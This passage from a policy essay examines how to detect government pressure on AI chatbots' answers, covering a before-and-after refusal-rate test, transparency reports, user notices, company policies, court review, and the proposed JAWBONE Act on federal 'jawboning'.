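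RSF concludes from Meta AI's refusal that compliance is technically possible, which is probably right. But the refusal doesn't prove that Meta was applying the sanctions, just as Gemini's remarks about lèse-majesté don't prove that Google was applying Thai law. RSF wants the EU to investigate OpenAI and open infringement proceedings over the other chatbots. Those proceedings would have to settle how far the sanctions require a chatbot to withhold a summary.

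This is rather odd compared with the Oversight Board's results. Models mentioned Thai law to a user in Australia, where it has no force, and provided material that the EU has banned. Whether a law shows up in a model's answers seems to depend more on what the developer trained the model to avoid than on where the law applies. A researcher who finds that a model's answers match a country's law can't assume that anyone enforced the law.

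### A test that could isolate state pressure

Researchers could get much closer to a cause by measuring the same model before and after an official order with a known date. Suppose a court orders a company to stop its chatbot from insulting the Turkish president. A researcher who has been requesting limericks about Erdoğan every day would know the refusal rate before the order and after it. Limericks about the Greek prime minister, whom the order doesn't mention, would serve as the comparison. The estimated effect is

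effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

where A is the refusal rate for Erdoğan, B the rate for the Greek prime minister, and 0 and 1 mark the periods before and after. If refusals rose from 10% to 45% for Erdoğan and from 10% to 20% for the Greek prime minister, the effect would be 35 − 10 = 25 points. The subtraction removes anything that made the model more cautious about politicians in general, such as a new safety policy.

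If both rates start at 14% and the order raises one of them to 34%, this test would need only about 115 answers per leader in each period to detect the change four times in five. Detecting a rise of five points would take about 1,600.

A few additions to the test would rule out most other explanations. Asking the same questions from inside and outside Turkey would show whether the company had limited the change to that country. Testing the consumer app as well as the developers' interface would catch filters that exist only in the app. Testing a model from a competitor that received no order would show whether something in the news had made companies in general more cautious.

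Tests have to run often enough to separate the effect of a government order from that of a company's update. xAI updated Grok three days before the Ankara court's order, so it might have taken daily tests to separate the two, and weekly tests could not have done so. Companies can also act before an order arrives, as Google did when it limited election answers, and the test would then understate the government's influence.

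It would help even more if an order were later lifted. A company that tightens its model when a rule takes effect and loosens it when a court suspends the rule is very probably responding to the rule. Minnesota's ban on AI nudification comes close to this sequence. xAI changed Grok in the state when the law took effect, and an appeals court later paused the law. Researchers could check whether Grok has changed back, though the law concerns images, not politics.

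This method depends on knowing when the government acted, and outsiders don't know when an official makes a private phone call. To detect informal pressure, researchers would have to work backward by testing models continuously and looking for a sudden rise in refusals to criticize one official, with no similar rise for comparable officials. Such a rise wouldn't prove that the official had called, but a journalist or plaintiff's lawyer could use it to decide which week of emails to request.

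The Oversight Board's responses could be the baseline for such a test in any of the ten places, if the March versions of the models can still be queried. Once a company replaces a model, the comparison becomes much weaker, because the new version reflects many different training decisions, any of which could have changed its answers about the king of Thailand.

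## Safeguards against hidden government influence, and how far they reach

Regular testing might show that a chatbot began refusing to mock a cabinet secretary in the second week of March, but finding out whether the secretary's staff asked for that requires a record or an account from someone involved. Companies and lawmakers have tried or proposed several safeguards: public reports of government demands, notices to users, company policies for resisting officials, review by officials or courts, and damages suits. Nearly all of them were developed for social networks, so we can partly only infer how well they would work for chatbots.

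Safeguards have to deal with government influence through written orders, private requests and changes in how a company trains its model. These overlap, because a company can carry out an order or a request by retraining its model. A model can also absorb a government's preferences from its training text without any official asking for anything.

### Public reports of demands

Meta, Google and X publish some figures on government requests to remove content. These figures depend on the company recognizing a demand, recording it and knowing what it changed in response. That is easy with a court order that lists 50 posts. But if an official phones to complain that a chatbot is unfair to a minister, an employee has to decide whether that was a demand or an opinion, and nobody outside the company will notice if the employee doesn't record it.

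In July 2026 the Oversight Board recommended that AI companies disclose and explain how they respond to government requests that affect a model's output, whether during training, fine-tuning or pre-release review, or after release. This suggests that companies were not already doing it well. The Board also found it unclear how AI companies deal with national speech laws that conflict with international human rights standards, or what principles they apply.

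Most of the company statements the Board cites describe goals for the models. Anthropic says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed, and xAI aims to "maximize" user control. Google's AI Principles and Anthropic's original constitution for Claude both mention human rights. Outsiders can't learn from these statements what a company does when a ministry objects to an answer, or how often that happens.

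A company's figures on government requests can also leave out attempts to influence what its model says. Police may ask a provider for a suspect's chat history, which is a demand for user data. A company could count every such request without mentioning a single attempt to change its model's answers, so readers need to know which kind of demand a low number covers before they take it as reassurance.

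A useful entry would give the date, the authority, the wording of the request and the law it cited. It would also list the countries affected and describe what the company changed, including whether the change was to a filter, a system prompt or the training. A researcher who had been testing the model could use the date to compare its answers before and after.

Training changes are harder to report well, even for an honest company. Suppose a provider responds to a complaint by removing some documents from its training data and adding 500 examples of polite refusal, while also making thousands of unrelated changes to the model. It can disclose both changes, but it may not know how much they altered the model's answers.

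### Notices to users

The Board also wants companies to tell users when a legal restriction, an explicit company policy, a government request or informal pressure has led to a refusal or influenced an answer. The notice should name the country and the restriction. In 2024, Meta began telling users when it had removed their posts because of a government request, as the Board had recommended. In India, it still doesn't name the authority that made the request.

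This notice has to come from the company's software, because a chatbot's explanations for its own refusals are unreliable. If a filter blocks an answer about the Thai king for users in Thailand, it can display a fixed message with the reason. That is the easiest case, and probably the kind OpenAI had in mind when it promised to tell users in the response if the law had required it to omit something.

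The software has nothing to react to when a model's habit comes from training. A model that has learned to leave a minister's scandal out of its answers will write a smooth paragraph about the minister's career without triggering a filter. The company could at most publish a general warning that it had adjusted how the model treats that minister.

Such a warning may not reach users, because businesses build their own products on these models. Someone who asks a bank's assistant a political question sees what the bank chooses to display. The Board therefore recommends that providers also describe their approach to these risks in the standard documentation they give business and government customers.

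Notices about private requests have a different weakness because they depend on the company admitting that it gave in. Few companies will tell users that they softened an answer because a regulator's office phoned. Companies that receive secret orders may be barred from disclosing them, as under India's confidentiality rule for blocking online content.

### Company policies for resisting demands

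A company can decide in advance how it will treat officials' demands. The most established model comes from the Global Network Initiative, the coalition that Meta belongs to. Its guidelines call on member companies to insist that governments follow their own legal procedures, to ask for the demand and its legal basis in writing, to interpret it narrowly, and to tell users about restrictions where the law permits. The Oversight Board cites these guidelines as an example AI companies could learn from.

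The Board's recommendations go further than the guidelines, which concern what governments demand. The Board also asks AI companies to look for and correct speech restrictions that their models have learned by accident. That would cover a model that applies Thai law to a user in Australia even though no Thai official has contacted anyone. But companies that join the Initiative accept its commitments, whereas only Meta has agreed to answer the Board. Meta has to respond to the Board's policy recommendations but does not have to follow them.

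Both draw on the idea that a company facing a bad law should comply as narrowly as it can. Social networks do this by hiding a post in one country and leaving it up elsewhere. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is a filter or system prompt used in only one country. A provider following this principle would therefore have to rule out retraining its main model to satisfy one government.

A company policy can be most useful against private requests. If the company bars employees from changing a model's political answers at an official's suggestion without a written demand and a lawyer's approval, the official has to put the request in writing or drop it. The company can also count written requests, disclose them and challenge them in court. The policy works only if the employee who takes the call recognizes it as a demand and the company's leaders would rather follow the policy than please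 the official.

Meta belongs to the Initiative but has an automated link with the Indian government, which is a reason to doubt how well membership protects against government influence. A company's policy can officially remain in force even when there are too many demands, with deadlines too short, for the company to apply it.

### Review by officials and courts

A written order gives reviewers the text, date and legal basis they need, and a court can strike it down if the company or the author sues. The process can still be slow or closed. India's review committee works in secret, and X's challenge to the country's takedown system has stalled. Officials who review their own government's orders also have less reason than a judge to find fault with them.

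Courts are an effective safeguard when the government acts openly against a company that is willing to sue. The best AI example so far is Anthropic's lawsuit in San Francisco over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, because the judge could examine the government's own documents and found its justification weak. When the government makes a request privately, a lawsuit can hardly begin until someone leaks an email or an official publicly takes credit for the request.

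If a company has already retrained its model, a court order against the officials won't bring back the old answers, and the company may no longer sell the old version.

### Why the First Amendment rule is hard to enforce

Damages suits are supposed to deter officials from violating the First Amendment. In *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (2026), Genevieve Lakier, the University of Chicago law professor who criticized Missouri's letters to AI companies, argues that American law now has a strong rule but weak means of enforcing it.

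Lakier interprets NRA v. Vullo as an absolute ban on government officials using threats or promised benefits to make a private company suppress speech, no matter how small the threat is or whether it works. Several appeals courts had previously asked whether the pressure was severe enough to overwhelm the company's will, and she thinks the Supreme Court rejected that approach. She concedes that lower courts may read Vullo more narrowly, because the justices wrote as though they were restating settled law.

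The first obstacle she describes is that a company usually loses more by suing than by giving in, because a regulator can hold up a merger, order a tax audit or open an investigation. In the 1970s the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) pressed television executives over family viewing and threatened their licenses, but the lawsuit came from the writers' union. When an Illinois sheriff pressed credit card companies to stop serving the classified-ads site Backpage, only the site sued.

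Outsiders have trouble finding out what happened, because plaintiffs normally can't demand officials' emails until their case has survived an early motion to dismiss. The NRA got past this stage partly because it had a confidential source, which most people whose posts disappear don't have.

Even a plaintiff who learns of the pressure must still meet the standing requirements of Murthy v. Missouri. Lakier points out that, after Murthy, speakers again have to prove that the pressure worked, a requirement Vullo had just removed. A company pressured by officials and angry customers at the same time can always attribute its decision to the customers.

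People who sue federal officials for suppressing their speech also have little chance of winning damages. A federal statute, Section 1983, lets people sue state officials for damages over constitutional violations, but no equivalent statute covers federal officials. A court order restricting future conduct does little for someone whose speech has already been removed.

The plaintiffs in Lakier's examples knew they had lost something, because the writers saw the effects on their scripts and Backpage saw that it had lost its card payments. A person who gets a vague answer from a chatbot has no such sign of a loss, so the problems Lakier describes are probably worse for AI.

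She proposes that federal and state officials disclose what they ask of companies, that Congress create a right to damages, and that lawmakers narrow the discretion that makes agencies frightening. She also suggests requiring companies to disclose the pressure they receive, which would be especially valuable for AI because American law can require OpenAI, but not a foreign ministry, to report a call the ministry made to the company.

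### The JAWBONE Act

Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a bill on June 11, 2026 that would adopt several of these ideas. The U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026) names AI providers alongside broadcasters and online services. As introduced, its main terms are:

- *Who could sue:* any "person aggrieved," including people who post online and the companies themselves. A state attorney general could also sue on behalf of residents.
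- *Whom they could sue:* federal agencies, officers and employees. Contractors and consultants count as employees.
- *For what:* coercing a company, or trying to, so that it adds, alters or removes lawful expression or limits somebody's use of its service.
- *What they could win:* compensation, legal costs and a court order, but no punitive damages.

Coercion would mean taking a hostile or unfavorable action, threatening one or implying that one is possible. Judges would consider factors similar to those they use now, such as tone and regulatory power. They would also consider whether the message was private, carried a disclaimer that it had no legal force, or led the company to act against its own policies. That last factor could help in AI cases, because a court could compare a company's conduct with any rules the company has published for its model.

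The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on September 16 by 18 votes to 10, with three Democrats joining the Republicans, according to Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026). The committee adopted an amended text from Cruz that narrowed the exemption for investigations and law enforcement, so that it covers only federal law rather than both federal and state law. The full Senate does not appear to have voted on the bill by early December.

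#### What it would change for an AI case

Under the bill, the teacher in Ohio who suspects that a cabinet secretary's staff caused a chatbot to refuse her satirical poem could seek damages from the federal government. She would therefore no longer have to show that the same thing was likely to happen again. If the government asked the judge to dismiss her case, the judge could allow her 30 days, and then up to 30 more, to collect evidence for her reply. Her damages would be tiny, but a lawyer might take the case because the government would have to pay her legal fees if she won.

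Cruz was only partly right when he told the committee that the bill would give standing to people whose speech had suffered. Congress can create a right to sue and a remedy, but the Constitution requires an injury that the defendant caused, so the teacher would still have to connect the refusal she received to the staff. Suits over failed threats would mainly help the companies, since a user whose chatbot never changed has probably lost nothing.

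The bill protects "information", which it defines as lawful expression covered by the First Amendment. If courts decide that a chatbot's output is not speech, a threat meant to make the model more favorable to a president might fall outside the act. The bill's findings state that AI providers have a right to independent editorial judgment, but that wouldn't settle the constitutional question.

The bill's wording also leaves some doubt about training. For online services, the bill covers pressure to change a content moderation policy. For AI, it covers only pressure to alter what the system generates or to limit people's use of it. A demand to retrain a model so that it stops criticizing a secretary should still qualify, because its purpose is to alter what the model generates. It is less certain that a demand to rewrite the company's published rules for the model would qualify. The provider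 could argue that a chatbot is also an online service, so the policy clause would apply.

Several known disputes over AI would fall outside the bill, because Andrew Bailey was a state official when he wrote to the companies about their rankings of presidents, and the officials in India and Turkey answer to other governments. Federal agencies could still give directions about their own official use of a model, so the bill would mostly allow the "woke AI" purchasing rules, but it might prohibit an agency from threatening to cancel a contract over a chatbot's public version. The Federal Trade Commission could invoke the law enforcement exemption if it acted on its accuracy theory, but it would have to prove that the exemption applied and that its action did not violate the First Amendment.

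Officials might also be able to claim qualified immunity despite the bill. It would stop them from claiming immunity on the ground that they believed the speech was unprotected, but Maria Vullo, the New York regulator in the NRA case, won immunity on a different ground, that the law had been unclear in 2018. Plaintiffs could probably avoid this defense by suing the agency, since qualified immunity protects only individuals.

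#### The public log

The reporting duty might matter more than the lawsuits. Reason's *Two Senators Offer a Bipartisan Solution to Censorship by Proxy* relays an example from FIRE, the free-speech group, in which a tax official privately threatens to audit Facebook's executives unless the company deletes a user, who would never know about the threat. The bill would require agencies to submit to a central portal, at least every 120 days, their communications with AI providers, online services and broadcasters about what those companies publish. The White House science office would run a searchable public website summarizing each communication, including any explicit or implied request to change content.

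The duty applies even without coercion, so a polite email would count. It also covers messages about a company's standards and policies, which partly closes the gap in the rules on lawsuits. If a provider filed a complaint, the science office would have 15 days to send it to the agency's inspector general and the leaders of two congressional committees. Inspectors general would audit each agency's reporting at least every two years.

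The log would be incomplete. Agencies would find the communications through "reasonable efforts," including employees' own reports, and the bill sets no specific penalty for an employee who doesn't report a call. An official who made an improper threat would have the strongest reason not to report it. The log would cover messages from officials to companies but not from companies to officials, so if a provider asked a White House aide what would please the president, only the aide's reply would be covered. Agencies would leave out classified information, and the science office could black out anything exempt under the Freedom of Information Act, although the heads of the two committees would see the full record.

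It would also take time to become useful. The government would have a year after enactment to write the technical standards, and a call could then go unreported for up to four months, by which time the provider might have replaced the model.

Cruz has promised to bring another bill, sponsored by Senator Eric Schmitt, before the committee. Roll Call reports that it would remove a platform's Section 230 protection if the platform made content decisions based on government communications, except for legitimate law enforcement or national security. This would reverse India's conditional safe harbor, since a company would lose its protection for obeying officials. The bill would do little about chatbots, whose answers probably have no Section 230 protection to lose.

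### Would liability silence useful warnings?

Officials sometimes have good reasons to contact AI companies. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, gave the example of an Energy Department employee who asks a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium. She argued that because there are no federal standards for AI, the exemption for enforcing federal law wouldn't apply, and the company or a user could sue the employee. Her amendment would have removed the references to communications with AI providers, as well as the portal. It failed 15 to 13.

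Vullo made a broader version of this argument to the Supreme Court. She warned that a ruling for the NRA would "wreak havoc at all levels of government," because regulators wouldn't know when they could safely criticize a company. Lakier takes this worry seriously for the Fifth Circuit's test, which bans "significant encouragement." Under that test, the FBI might break the law by telling a platform that an account is a front for the Islamic State and persuading it to close the account.

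Lakier thinks the Vullo rule avoids this result because it applies only when an official tells a company what to do and ties a penalty or benefit to whether it complies. Officials can protect themselves by explaining why they think the material is unlawful or dangerous and stating which powers they lack. The FBI issued guidelines along these lines before the Supreme Court decided Murthy. Lakier accepts that some cautious regulators will still keep quiet, but she thinks the rule is worthwhile despite this.

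Lakier's reply also answers most of Cantwell's objection about lawsuits. The JAWBONE Act prohibits coercion, so an employee who explains the danger and asks for a change, without hinting at consequences, would have a strong defense. If an employee lost such a case after an honest mistake, the government would pay the judgment unless a court found the conduct willful and wanton. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Senate Committee Passes Bi-Partisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning* (2026) endorses the bill partly because officials could still share information and respond to emergencies.

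Some risk remains, since the company might depend on the department for contracts and interpret an ordinary request as a threat. A frank warning about a dangerous model is also the kind of message an agency's lawyers might hold back for a week.

Cantwell's objection has more force against the log. A polite warning about uranium would still have to be reported. Unless the warning was classified or fell under one of the information act's exemptions, the public website might carry a summary revealing which model gave away too much. Congress could delay publication until the company had fixed the problem. A general exemption for safety would be riskier, because officials who wanted to suppress criticism would have an incentive to call it a safety matter, as critics say the Biden White House did over Covid.

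### How the safeguards compare

| Safeguard | What someone has to know | Written order | Private request | Change made in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public report of demands | The company must recognize and record the demand | Works unless secrecy rules forbid it | Works only if staff record the call | Can list the demand and the step taken, but hardly its effect |
| Notice to users | The company's software must detect that a restriction shaped the answer | Works well for a filter | Works only if the company admits giving in | A general warning at best |
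| Company policy | Staff must recognize a demand when they hear one | Can narrow the order or lead to a challenge | Can force the official to put it in writing | Can rule out retraining for one government |
| Review by officials or courts | The reviewer needs the order or other evidence | Can overturn it, often slowly | Seldom starts without a leak or a boast | Can restrain officials but not restore the model |
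| Damages suit, current US law | The plaintiff must identify the official, the threat and its effect | Possible against state officials, rarely against federal ones | The same limits, and proof is scarce | Cause is very hard to prove |
| Damages suit, JAWBONE Act if enacted | The same, with help from the public log | Federal officials only, with lawful enforcement exempt | Covers threats, even failed ones, but not polite requests | Probably covers threats meant to force retraining |
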